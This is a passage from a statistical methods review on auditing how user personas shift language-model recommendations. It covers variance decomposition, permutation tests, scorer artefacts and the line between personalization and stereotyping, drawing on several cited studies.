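| Persona and wording, on the same company's other model | 0.42 | Model: 0.08 |
| Persona and wording, on the other company's models | 0.34 | Company, beyond model: 0.08 |

With these results, a researcher could say that changing the persona affected the recommendations more than changing the provider, and that both had less effect than rerunning the same prompt, which alone produced a non-overlap of 0.50. Because some models write longer lists, the researcher should repeat the analysis using only the first three brands in each answer.

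*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) sets a precedent for comparing personas across wordings. Two language models each rewrote the same complaints for a range of personas, and the researchers measured how far apart the resulting decisions were. Decisions for different personas were only 1.1% further apart than decisions for the same persona when the two texts came from different rewriting models (95% interval 0.7% to 1.5%).

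To test whether the drop for personas could be due to chance, the researcher can use a permutation test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one for two prompts:

1. Collect the same number of answers to each prompt.
2. Calculate the similarities within one prompt's answers and between the two prompts' answers, and measure the gap between the two sets of similarities.
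3. Shuffle all the answers, deal them into two new groups of the same size, and calculate the gap again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one, counting the real one as an extra shuffle.

The test shuffles labels among whole answers rather than among similarity scores, because each answer contributes to many scores and so the scores aren't independent. If the prompt makes no difference, the labels are interchangeable, and the real gap should be similar to the gaps after shuffling.

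In the larger experiment, shuffling individual answers would only show that answers differ among the 24 persona prompts, which could be due to wording. Testing the personas themselves requires keeping all the answers to each wording together and shuffling which first wording is paired with which second wording. The same shuffled pairing must be used for every request, because an odd wording may affect the answers to all of them. If answers overlap more between two wordings of the same persona than between shuffled pairs, the model is responding to what the persona says about the buyer.

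A permutation test gives a p-value but not an interval for the size of the effect. To get an interval, the researcher would draw 40 requests and 12 personas with replacement, keep both wordings and all the answers for each combination, leave out pairs of a persona with itself, and recalculate the drops in the table, repeating the whole procedure a few thousand times. The four models would stay fixed, because two per company are too few to represent everything a company offers. If the 40 requests vary about as much as the eight in the audit did, the part of the standard error that comes from requests would fall from about 0.02 to below 0.01. The number of personas would then limit precision most, so a researcher with a larger budget should add personas before adding runs.

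Without collecting new answers, Jack and colleagues could measure how large a shift unequal pooling produces by itself. For each request and model in the audit, they could shuffle the persona labels on the existing answers and recalculate the shift exactly as before, with the same halves of five and pools of ten. If the shuffled shifts for GPT-5.4 mini at low effort centre on −0.13, as in the third example, the reported −0.12 is no evidence of a persona effect. If they centre on +0.05, the effect is larger than the audit reports.

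## Dividing the variance within a single experiment

An overlap score compares answers two at a time. Researchers can also reduce each answer to one number, such as how many brands it recommends, or 1 if it recommends HubSpot and 0 if it doesn't. They can then work out how much of that number's variance comes from the model, the prompt and chance. These shares of the variance all come from the same answers and have the same denominator, which avoids the brand audit's problem of mismatched pools and baselines.

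### One equation for every answer

In their experiment on uses for a plastic bottle, Haase and colleagues described every answer with this equation:

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Y_mpr is the score of run *r* of prompt *p* on model *m*, and μ is the average of all the scores. α_m is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β_p is the same for the prompt. The interaction, (αβ)_mp, covers cases where a prompt affects one model more than another. The residual, ε_mpr, is what remains, which here is the difference between reruns.

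Suppose two models recommend software to two buyers, and the score is the percentage of free products in the answer. These averages are invented:

| | Solo founder | Procurement executive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The models' averages lie 10 points above and below the overall average, so the variance from the model is 10² = 100. The personas' averages lie 5 points above and below it, which gives a variance of 25. Adding the two effects predicts 65% for the founder on model A, but the actual rate is 70%. The prediction is off by 5 points for every combination of model and persona, so the interaction adds another 25. If reruns have a standard deviation of 10 points, they add 100. The total variance is 250, of which 40% comes from the model, 10% from the persona, 10% from the interaction and 40% from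 reruns.

The persona accounts for 10% of the variance, but its effect differs greatly between the models. On model A, the share of free products is 20 percentage points higher in the founder's answers than in the executive's, while on model B the persona makes no difference.

An experiment with only one model needs just two variance components, one for personas and one for reruns. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, divides the persona variance by the sum of the two. This ratio is the reliability coefficient G from *The Dice Roll Method*, calculated for a single run.

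### An audit of scholar recommendations

The largest experiment of this kind had models recommend people rather than products. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none from Anthropic. The prompt assigned the model a role, either a PhD student looking for an advisor or a director or recruiter looking to hire, and placed it in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. The model then had to recommend one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a particular subfield.

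The researchers crossed two roles, five countries, three prompt languages, six fields with two subfields each, two levels of seniority and three list lengths to produce 2,160 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for 928,800 queries in total. The researchers looked up the recommended scholars in publication databases and scored the lists on 19 measures.

For each measure, they reported how much of the variance each factor explained, using a statistic called omega-squared:

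ω² = (SS_factor − df_factor × MS_residual) / (SS_total + MS_residual)

SS_total is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their overall average. SS_factor is the part of SS_total that the factor explains, and df_factor is the number of versions of the factor minus one. MS_residual is the unexplained sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, which is roughly the unexplained variance per answer.

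Omega-squared subtracts the share of variance that a factor would explain by chance even if it had no effect. If 43 equally good models answer ten prompts each, their averages will differ by chance, and those differences will account for about 42/429 of the variance, or 10%. Subtracting that share leaves roughly zero. In the scholar audit, the correction is under a tenth of a percentage point because there are so many answers.

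| Measure | Model | Persona's country | Number of scholars requested | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer has the required format | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Model refuses | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Same names when rerun | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Scholar exists | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Scholar works in the persona's country | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Ethnic diversity of the list | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
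| Diversity of countries in the list | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| List matches all scholars in publication counts | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Share of highly cited scholars | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The choice of model largely determined whether an answer was usable, but had little effect on the sort of scholar recommended. It accounted for between 0.02 and 0.07 of the variance in each of the 14 measures of the scholars' fields, seniority, countries, demographics and prominence. The number of scholars requested had a large effect on some of these measures because a list of one person can't have the same mix as a whole profession.

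The persona's country accounted for up to 0.31 of the variance. The assigned role and the prompt's language each accounted for 0.00, after rounding, on all 19 measures.

### Why the role had so little effect

This result is compatible with the brand audit, in which a different buyer persona lowered the overlap between lists by 0.12 to 0.20. The audits varied different things and measured different outcomes.

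Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues tested only two roles, and both needed much the same people. A student who wants to study topology and a university that wants to hire a topologist are both looking for a good topologist, whereas a solo founder and a procurement executive have different budgets and needs. The scholar audit also assigned its roles to the model, while the brand audit's personas described the user.

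The 19 measures also describe the composition of a list rather than the names on it. If the student's list and the recruiter's list shared no names but had the same mix of countries, genders and citation counts, the role would have no effect on those measures, even though the Jaccard similarity between the lists would be 0.

The researchers compared names only between reruns of the same prompt. The average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.12 for most versions of the prompt, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for brands. Even a persona that replaced every name could lower an overlap of 0.08 by only 0.08, which is a smaller drop than any in the brand audit.

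The persona's country had an effect because it acted as a constraint. The prompt listed only the field and subfield as criteria, but someone recruiting in Japan probably wants people who can work there. Compared with placing the persona in Germany, placing it in Japan raised the proportion of scholars who worked in the persona's country by about 18 percentage points, while placing it in Ecuador lowered the proportion by about 30 points. Naming a country in a buyer persona has a similar, partly mechanical effect.

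The equation for the scholar audit also has no interaction terms. If a role made half of the models recommend more prominent scholars and the other half less prominent ones, the two effects would cancel out in the role's share of the variance and end up in the residual.

### A creative persona and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues had 12 models answer ten prompts 100 times each, and they did include the interaction between model and prompt. It accounted for 12% of the variance in originality, which an automated scorer rated from 1 to 5, and about 11% of the variance in the number of ideas. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality and the prompt for 36%.

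Only one of the ten prompts contains a persona, which casts the model as the most creative person on the planet. The others include an example, a list of things to avoid, a step-by-step procedure, a few rewordings and a version full of typos. The 36% is therefore the share for prompt changes in general, not for personas.

The persona prompt had the highest average originality, 3.89 compared with 3.49 for the plain request. But a prompt that told the model to think across areas such as art and survival scored 3.88, so raising originality didn't require a persona. The persona's effect also varied a lot between models. It raised Grok 4.1's score from 3.52 to 4.39, but Llama 3.3's only from 3.39 to 3.51. The interaction between prompt and model measures this kind of difference.

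A prompt can have a large effect even when prompts account for a small share of the variance. The persona prompt reduced the average number of ideas from 58 to 20, yet all ten prompts together accounted for only 4% of the variance in that number. The models differed even more, from an average of 11 ideas for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT-5.2. Reruns also varied widely. GPT-5.1 averaged 216 ideas for the plain request, with a standard deviation of 132.

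### Averaging several runs

These shares apply to single answers. If a researcher averages *n* runs for each combination of model and prompt, the variance of that average is

σ²_model + σ²_prompt + σ²_interaction + σ²_rerun / *n*.

Only the rerun component shrinks. The other shares therefore grow, although the model and the prompt affect the answers exactly as before:

| | Originality, one answer | Originality, average of ten | Number of ideas, one answer | Number of ideas, average of ten |
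|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 45.2% | 51.3% | 73.6% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 40.3% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 15.5% |
| Reruns | 10.6% | 1.2% | 33.7% | 4.8% |

The single-answer columns are relevant to a user who asks once, and the other columns to a company that tracks its average visibility over many runs.

Repeated runs don't shrink the interaction either, so they can't show whether a persona has the same effect on other models. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the creative persona's average effect on the number of ideas across models like these. If *M* models answer both prompts *n* times each, the differences between the models' averages cancel, and the error variance of the estimate is 2(σ²_interaction/*M* + σ²_rerun/(*M* × *n*)). With the components above, three models that answer each prompt ten times give an error variance equal to 9.5% of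 the variance of a single answer. Twelve models that answer each prompt once give 7.4%, with 24 answers instead of 60.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this calculation to whole evaluations by dividing each random component by the number of versions or runs averaged over. In a test of whether chatbot answers were safe, using three prompt wordings and three judging models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using five wordings and eight runs of each combination cut it by only another 3% and cost 120 times as much as the original design.

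Messing treats only some factors as random. Prompt wordings can be a sample of the wordings someone might have used, so averaging over more of them gives a better estimate. Temperature and model are decisions, and Messing recommends reporting how the result changes with them. A brand audit would therefore report ChatGPT's and Claude's results separately if readers care about those two assistants in particular.

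### Shares depend on the versions tested

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result to the scholar audit. Seven models filled in an ADHD symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36, either with no persona or while playing people with low, moderate or high levels of symptoms. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, the model for 0.3%, the prompt format for 0.5% and the residual for 6.8%. A high share for the persona was almost guaranteed, because the personas described how severe the symptoms were and the questionnaire measured those same symptoms.

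The extreme personas also raised the persona's share of the variance. The average scores were 1.2 for the low persona, 14.7 for no persona, 18.5 for the moderate persona and 29.0 for the high persona. Scores in the no-persona and moderate conditions each had a standard deviation of about 4. If the experiment had compared only those two conditions, with equal numbers of scores in each, the persona's share would have been about 17%.

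The model's share in the scholar audit depends just as much on which models the researchers chose. QwQ 32B gave a valid answer to only 7% of the queries, Qwen3 235B to 21% and Phi-4 mini to 27%, while most of the other models were above 90%. Without those three, the model's share of the variance in validity would fall from 0.41 to about 0.19. The model would therefore probably account for much less than 0.41 of that variance in an audit that compares only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

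Japan has a similar influence on the persona's share. Personas in Japan received lists with an average ethnic diversity of 0.02, compared with 0.26 to 0.32 for the other four countries. Leaving out Japan would remove about 96% of the variance between the countries' averages. If nothing else changed, the share of variance due to country would drop from 0.24 to roughly 0.01.

In the bottle experiment, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality. Much of that share comes from the three prompts that pushed hardest for original ideas: the creative persona, the list of areas to think about and the warning against generic ideas. If Haase and colleagues had tested only the plain request and its four minor variations, the prompt's share would have been under 10%, assuming the other variance components stayed the same.

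Each share depends on which personas, prompts and models the experiment includes. Persona would account for a smaller share of the variance in a brand audit with ten small software buyers in one country than in one that included a London shop owner and a German finance manager, even if both used the same models and requests.

### Reruns, wording and models in survey answers

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) compares variation across reruns, persona wordings and models. In the study, 12 models answered ten survey questions about cultural values, covering topics such as happiness, trust and whether abortion is justifiable. Researchers often use such answers to place a model on a map of the world's cultures.

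The researchers calculated three standard deviations. For reruns, they sent one prompt to each model with ten different random seeds. For wording, they used 30 system prompts that told the model to answer as an ordinary human being, described in ten ways (a typical person or a world citizen, for example) and in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For differences between models, they took the spread of the models' average answers to each question. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

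(spread between reruns + spread between wordings) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers to score, and the median was 0.87. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

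The 42% depends on how the researchers combined the two kinds of noise. They added the standard deviations, which they describe as an upper bound. If reruns and wordings each have a spread of 0.6 and models have a spread of 1, the ratio is 1.2 and the combination fails. If the two sources are independent, however, their variances add, so the total spread is √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85 and the combination passes.

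The figures for commercial models have further problems. Claude's rerun spread was zero on every question because the researchers couldn't vary its seed, so its real rerun variation wasn't measured. They also say they left GPT-4o at its default temperature at every stage. If so, its spread between wordings already includes some rerun variation, and adding the rerun spread counts that part twice. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and this double counting may have inflated that number.

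All 30 prompts described the same generic human, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of changing who the persona is. It shows that tone and small wording changes can move survey answers nearly as much as changing the model. A low ratio, such as GPT-4o mini's median of 0, doesn't prove that the measurement is good, because a model can give the same answer every time without that answer reflecting anyone's culture.

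### When the scoring tool may be the cause

A variance share also depends on how the researcher turns an answer into a number. The clearest warning comes from a correction that Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, made to an earlier analysis. The data were 12,933 answers to questions about 20 brands in eight languages, from systems of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. An automated classifier scored how positive or negative each answer was. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance and looked by far the most important factor. Żatuchin then removed the English answers and repeated the analysis:

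| Component | All eight languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| Brand | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Provider | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Residual | 69.3% | 91.3% |
| Total variance | 0.0415 | 0.0145 |

Removing any other language left the language share at about 27% or 28%. The classifier had rated 36.5% of the English answers negative, and 0.7% of those in the other seven languages.

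Żatuchin doesn't conclude that English answers are more critical of brands, because the difference in scores may come from the classifier rather than the answers. The classifier was trained to rate sentiment on tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one of them in the study, so its ratings of Czech, Estonian or Polish answers may not be comparable. It also processed only the first 2,000 characters of each answer and had no information about which brand the question concerned, so criticism of a competitor could lower the score.

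The way the score is calculated makes small differences look large. If "neutral" is the most likely of the three ratings, the score is exactly 0, as it was for 92% of the answers. Otherwise, the score is the classifier's confidence in its rating, with a minus sign if the rating is negative. With three ratings, that confidence is always at least a third, so a slight change in tone can make the score jump from 0 to −0.4.

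In the brand row, the share rose when English was removed, even though the brand's variance fell by 47%. This happened because the total variance fell by 65%. Since the totals differ, subtracting 5.1% from 26.5% doesn't give the contribution of English. Comparing shares between experiments requires the variances as well as the percentages.

The scholar audit found no effect of language, but its automatic matching has weaknesses. When Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues checked 38 recommended scholars by hand, they found that the program had confirmed only one of the three correct affiliations and two of the four correct fields. These counts are too small to give a reliable error rate, but the program could miss more scholars in some countries than in others. If so, part of the persona's 0.22 share of the variance for scholars who work in the right country would come from matching errors.

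The ethnicity measure is uncertain too. A program inferred ethnicity from names, and two people who did the same agreed on only 64 of 100 names. The program also puts all Asian scholars in one category, which may help explain the low diversity of the lists for Japan.

In the safety test, Messing had three language models judge 141 chatbot answers under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. Disagreement between judges about particular answers was the largest source of variance, at 43.9%, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 5%. A researcher who used only one judge could not detect this disagreement.

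Messing's percentages also depend on the scale. About 94% of the judgments were "safe", and the logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When Messing repeated the analysis on that scale, the share of variance from disagreement about particular answers rose from 44% to 87%, though the order of the components stayed much the same. The same issue would arise with a brand that appears in nearly every answer or hardly any, so an auditor should check whether the components rank the same way on both scales.

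Boustanifar and Mansouri's earnings-call study had models from seven companies score the same transcripts. On average, differences between the transcripts accounted for only 34.4% of the variance in a score, and for the proportion of specific words they accounted for 4%. The rest came from the models that did the scoring. A study that used one of those models to score answers to different personas could attribute to the persona a difference that another scorer wouldn't find.

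In a brand audit, the scorer is whatever turns an answer into a list of recommended brands. Jack and colleagues used two judging models that often disagreed about the same answer. The researchers could find out how much of the rerun variation comes from the judges by having the same judges read each answer several times and having people check a sample of answers for each persona.

### What the residual contains

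In the scholar audit, the residual combines the language model's randomness with interactions, because the equation left interactions out. It therefore includes every case in which a country mattered more for one field than another, or a role mattered more for one model than another. The residual ranged from 0.50 to 0.88, so treating all of it as randomness would make chance the largest factor in nearly everything. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, so they could use their existing data to separate interactions from rerun variation. Żatuchin warns of the same problem with the sentiment scores, whose residual of 69% or 91% also includes interactions. The correction withdraws the earlier version's advice on how many repeated queries to run.

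A residual can be large even when the data contain no random draws. Schwager and colleagues used answer probabilities instead of sampled answers, yet much of the variation remained unexplained. They attribute this to interactions between parts of the prompt.

The opposite mistake is to attribute chance variation to the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much test scores vary when the wording of a question changes. If a model samples its answers at random and answers each wording only once, rerun variation is counted as part of the wording component. The paper therefore treats that component as an upper bound on the effect of wording. A persona audit with one answer per persona would exaggerate the persona's share in the same way.

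A split that suits persona audits better comes from Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*. They varied what the user wanted, such as how long a delivery route with a certain number of stops would take. They also reworded each request by translating it through two other languages and back into English. With several answers to every wording, the variance divides into three parts that add up to 1:

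- the variance between the average answers to different requests;
- the variance between the average answers to different wordings of the same request;
- the variance between answers to the same wording.

In a brand audit, the buyer's persona would take the place of the request. For each model, an auditor could then divide the variance in whether a particular brand appears among the persona's content, its wording and rerun variation. Kunievsky and Evans caution that rerun variation itself comes from a mix of random sampling, the model's uncertainty about the answer, and questions that have many acceptable answers.

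## When a recommendation should change with the persona

Even if an auditor could measure the persona's share of the variance perfectly, that share wouldn't show whether the persona should have changed the recommendations. Persona effects could be the same size in a model that leaves out software the buyer can't use and in one that steers women towards cheaper products. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to check which fact in the persona changed the list and whether the change helped the buyer.

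### Relevant facts, stereotypes and irrelevant details

Some facts about a buyer change which products meet the request, so they should also change the recommendations. A London shop owner needs payroll software that handles British taxes, and a founder with $20 a month can't afford a product that costs $200.

A model stereotypes a user when it relies on the user's group to fill in a need the user never mentioned. In Profound's test, high-income users got brands whose typical T-shirt cost $140 or more. They had stated their income but not what they wanted to spend on a T-shirt, and many rich people buy ordinary ones.

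Other details are irrelevant to the request. A buyer's first name or favourite colour shouldn't affect which CRM software a model recommends, so any change beyond what reruns and extra prompt text would cause is a mistake.

A fact about the user can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) grades what an assistant remembers by how much it matters to the question. A taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but might matter when the user orders dinner, while being vegetarian always matters to a dinner order. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes "baiting" questions, which look related to something the model knows about the user but aren't. (A vegetarian who asks how restaurants price steak doesn't want a meat-free menu.) Some facts are also too sensitive to bring up. In an example from *PersonaMem-v3* (2026),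 a hotel recommendation shouldn't mention that the user once looked into cosmetic surgery.

In *When More Data Is Not Enough*, Askour and Merimi (2026) tested how the relevance of information affects recommendations, using the catalogue of a large furniture retailer. They gave a recommender all 32 combinations of five pieces of information about the situation and judged whether its suggestions fitted the customer's request and the retailer's constraints. Relevant information improved the suggestions, while irrelevant information made them worse and the catalogue search less stable. The experiment used only one request and two invented customers, and the information described the retailer's circumstances rather than the buyer. But it shows why an auditor can't count every change in recommendations as successful personalization.

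For demographic traits, some researchers apply a stricter rule. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, treats using the speaker's gender as appropriate only when the speaker asks for it. In its product test, the options are identical except for a label such as "Men's", so the model can follow the request without guessing what men like.

### Race in university and neighbourhood recommendations

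Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied a trait for which it is hard to separate help from stereotype in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, which Jack and colleagues cite as the precedent for their brand audit. The published version came out in 2025 and uses data from February of that year. Newer models have since replaced all seven that were tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

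The researchers sent about 120,000 requests, half for universities and half for neighbourhoods. The university requests came from imaginary American high school students who gave their grades, test scores and preferences. The neighbourhood requests came from graduates who were moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago and had a monthly budget. Each answer had to name five universities or neighbourhoods.

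Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others stated it ("Keep in mind that I am Black"), used features of a dialect, or mentioned a sport, club, job or hobby that the models themselves had listed as stereotypical of a racial group. The researchers then looked up the recommended places in US government statistics and calculated how closely they matched the user's race:

Mean share = (1/*n*) Σ (people of the user's race in place *i* / all people in place *i*), summed over the *n* recommended places.

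If four universities are each 5% Black and a fifth is 80% Black, the mean share is 20%. The table gives the mean share for university recommendations, averaged over the seven models:

| User's race | No sign of race | Dialect | Associated activity | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Black | 9.0% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Hispanic | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 32.4% |
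| White | 79.7% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 81.3% |

(The first column adds up to 103%, so the categories must overlap.)

Stating a race other than White at least doubled the share. Much of the rise for Black students probably came from historically Black colleges. As the example shows, one such college in a list of five can raise the average a lot, so most of the list may have stayed the same. The wording also matters, because "Keep in mind" is a request to use the information and "I'm a solo founder" isn't.

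Implied race had much smaller effects on university recommendations, and dialect had hardly any. Activities mattered more for neighbourhoods. For Black users, the mean share rose from 10.4% with no sign of race to 21.0% with an associated activity and 37.0% with race stated. (These averages leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published neighbourhood figures repeat its university figures, apparently by mistake.)

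Kantharuban and colleagues treat the effect of mentioning activities as evidence that models infer race and act on it, but part of the effect could come from the activity's relevance to the request. Someone who volunteers with an organization that serves Black communities may want to live near it, whatever their own race. The comparison requests used generic phrases such as "I play sports", so they don't separate the user's interest in the activity from the model's guess about the user's race.

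The researchers also compared the words in the models' explanations. When only dialect differed, "lenient" was among the words most associated with Hispanic students, and "work" was among those most associated with Black students. The lists contain only the most extreme words, but these include "even", "take" and "despite", so any single word is weak evidence of a stereotype.

Even when race is relevant, a model can use it badly. Llama 3.1 70B recommended so few neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black that only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents lived in them. More than half lived in the neighbourhoods that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended. A Black user who wanted to live among other Black people would have had far more choice than Llama's answers suggested.

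### Asking the model whether race mattered

After each list, the researchers asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models usually answered yes if the user had stated a race other than White, but at most 7.7% of the time if the user had only implied it. They rarely or never answered yes for White users.

When models denied that race had affected their recommendations, they were often wrong on average. When Llama 3.1 405B denied using race in its recommendations to Hispanic students, the universities it recommended had a mean Hispanic share of 10.1%, compared with 5.8% when the request gave no sign of race. Other denials were consistent with the data. The universities GPT-4o mini recommended to Black students had a mean Black share of 11.2% when it denied using race, the same as when it had no information about race.

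The model can give these denials without intending to deceive, because it generates its reply from the text of the conversation and doesn't consult a record of how it chose the universities. A "yes" is no more reliable as an explanation. A user who suspects that a detail mattered would learn more by sending the request several times in new chats, with and without the detail.

### Inferring identity from stereotypes

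A model can also infer things about a user that its replies don't show. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations and ran them on three small open models. A simulated user introduced themselves, with or without mentioning a demographic group, and then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In some conversations, these topics fitted a stereotype of a demographic group.

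The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the user's group from a model's internal activity. When users of Gemma 2 9B mentioned stereotypically Asian interests without stating a race, the probe predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. But when users then asked "What is my race?", none of the models named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers.

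Stating an identity made wrong inferences less common but didn't always prevent them. When users stated one gender and then mentioned interests associated with another, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

To reduce the problem, Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probes to steer the models. They multiplied the probe's weights for a chosen group by a constant and added the result to the model's internal activity before it produced each answer. This worked well for users who had stated their identity. The model ranked the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. For users who hadn't stated an identity, the researchers steered towards "no information" to stop the model from inferring one, but its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

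Yan, Wu and Le (2026) later had more success with a different intervention in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They asked five open models for film recommendations after paired conversations that differed only in their demographic cues. They calculated the difference in the model's internal activity between the two conversations, then removed activity in the direction of that difference while the model answered. On the three models where they tried this, it was often more effective than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. Whether they could remove one cue's influence without affecting another's depended on the model and the attribute. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

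Some of these influences are worth keeping. Only the cues that the user was Black and that the user was a child changed the recommended films on all five models. A child who talks about playground games should probably get different films from an adult. A Black user might welcome a list full of films about Black characters, or the list might be a crude guess, and we can't tell which from the size of the shift.

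### Three criteria for a persona's effect

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues define when a persona ought to affect a model's accuracy. They use three criteria:

- **Expertise advantage:** an expert persona should do at least as well as no persona.
- **Robustness:** an irrelevant attribute shouldn't change performance.
- **Fidelity:** performance should follow relevant attributes, so a persona with a university education should score higher than one with only primary school. The measure is Kendall's τ between the expected and actual order.

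Their nine open models usually met the first criterion. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, performance improved or didn't change significantly in 78% to 100% of the 27 tasks. One exception was Gemma 2 27B, which did significantly worse in 22% of tasks with the most specialized experts.

The models did less well on robustness. The worst name or colour changed accuracy significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse. Chance could explain the low end of this range. If each of six colours has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse when it has no effect, at least one will look significantly worse in up to about 14% of tasks. For twelve names, that share rises to about 26%, so chance can't explain 59%.

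The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order of education levels in 51% to 88% of tasks, but smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant pattern. The effects were small, with each step up in education raising accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested only tasks with correct answers and left open-ended tasks for later research. For an open-ended request such as "best CRM", each criterion needs a different measure.

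For recommendations, expertise advantage means that the persona's list suits the buyer at least as well as the plain list. An auditor can check part of this directly, such as whether each product is available in Britain and costs less than the stated budget. Solo founders could judge the rest by rating the two lists without knowing which was which. The auditor could test an assigned role such as "You are a procurement consultant" in the same way.

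Robustness is easier to adapt because researchers can test it with a placebo persona without knowing which list is best. This test is stricter than the original, which a model could pass even if it replaced every brand with one of equal quality.

An auditor can test fidelity when the attribute has an obvious order. For example, the auditor could state budgets of $10, $50 and $200 a month and check whether the typical price of the recommended software rises. Three typical prices can fall in six orders, so a model that ignored the budget would produce the expected order a sixth of the time by chance, and the test would need many requests. "German finance manager" and "American e-commerce operator" have no expected order, but the auditor can still check that the recommended products work in the persona's country.

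A model can pass the fidelity test by stereotyping. Profound's T-shirt results would pass, for example, because prices rose with income. Income should affect recommendations less than a stated budget does, but someone has to decide how much less.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding the criteria to the prompt, or by getting an answer without the persona and then asking the model to revise it. These methods made the largest models more robust but generally hurt the smaller ones. Revising a plain answer also tended to reduce fidelity, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer. When the task is a recommendation, staying close to the first answer might help keep good options that the persona would otherwise remove.

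### Useful options that disappear

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how many good options a model drops when it is given a user profile. They combined 50 profiles with 100 open-ended requests for advice and pooled the models' answers to get about 20 options per request. For each user, they marked the useful options and calculated the proportion that the model had included.

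GPT-5.4 mini included 86.5% of the useful options without a profile and 46.9% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 86.2% to 40.1%. These are the two models in the brand audit.

Leaving out useful options isn't always harmful, because a buyer may prefer three good suggestions to twelve. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a regression in the same paper estimates the profile's effect on this proportion at only 0.055. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is 5.5 percentage points, far less than the drops of about 40 points for these models.

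Wang and colleagues then told the models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile. With a profile and past conversations in the prompt, this instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding needless personal references from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100, but the proportion of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. A model can therefore stop mentioning the profile while the profile still limits what it recommends.

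### Whether people prefer personalized answers

Two large experiments asked people to judge personalized answers, though neither tested product recommendations.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model. The second had the person's demographics in its prompt, sometimes with a summary of their preferences. The researchers had trained the third and fourth on everyone's earlier ratings, and the fourth also had a component for each person.

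| Model | Chosen as best first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal component | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% |

Adding personal information to the prompt, the method closest to persona conditioning, did worse than adding nothing. Most of the difference seems to come from length, because these answers were the shortest and people tended to choose longer ones. The difference in people's choices was no longer significant after adjustment for length. The personal information may not have made the answers worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

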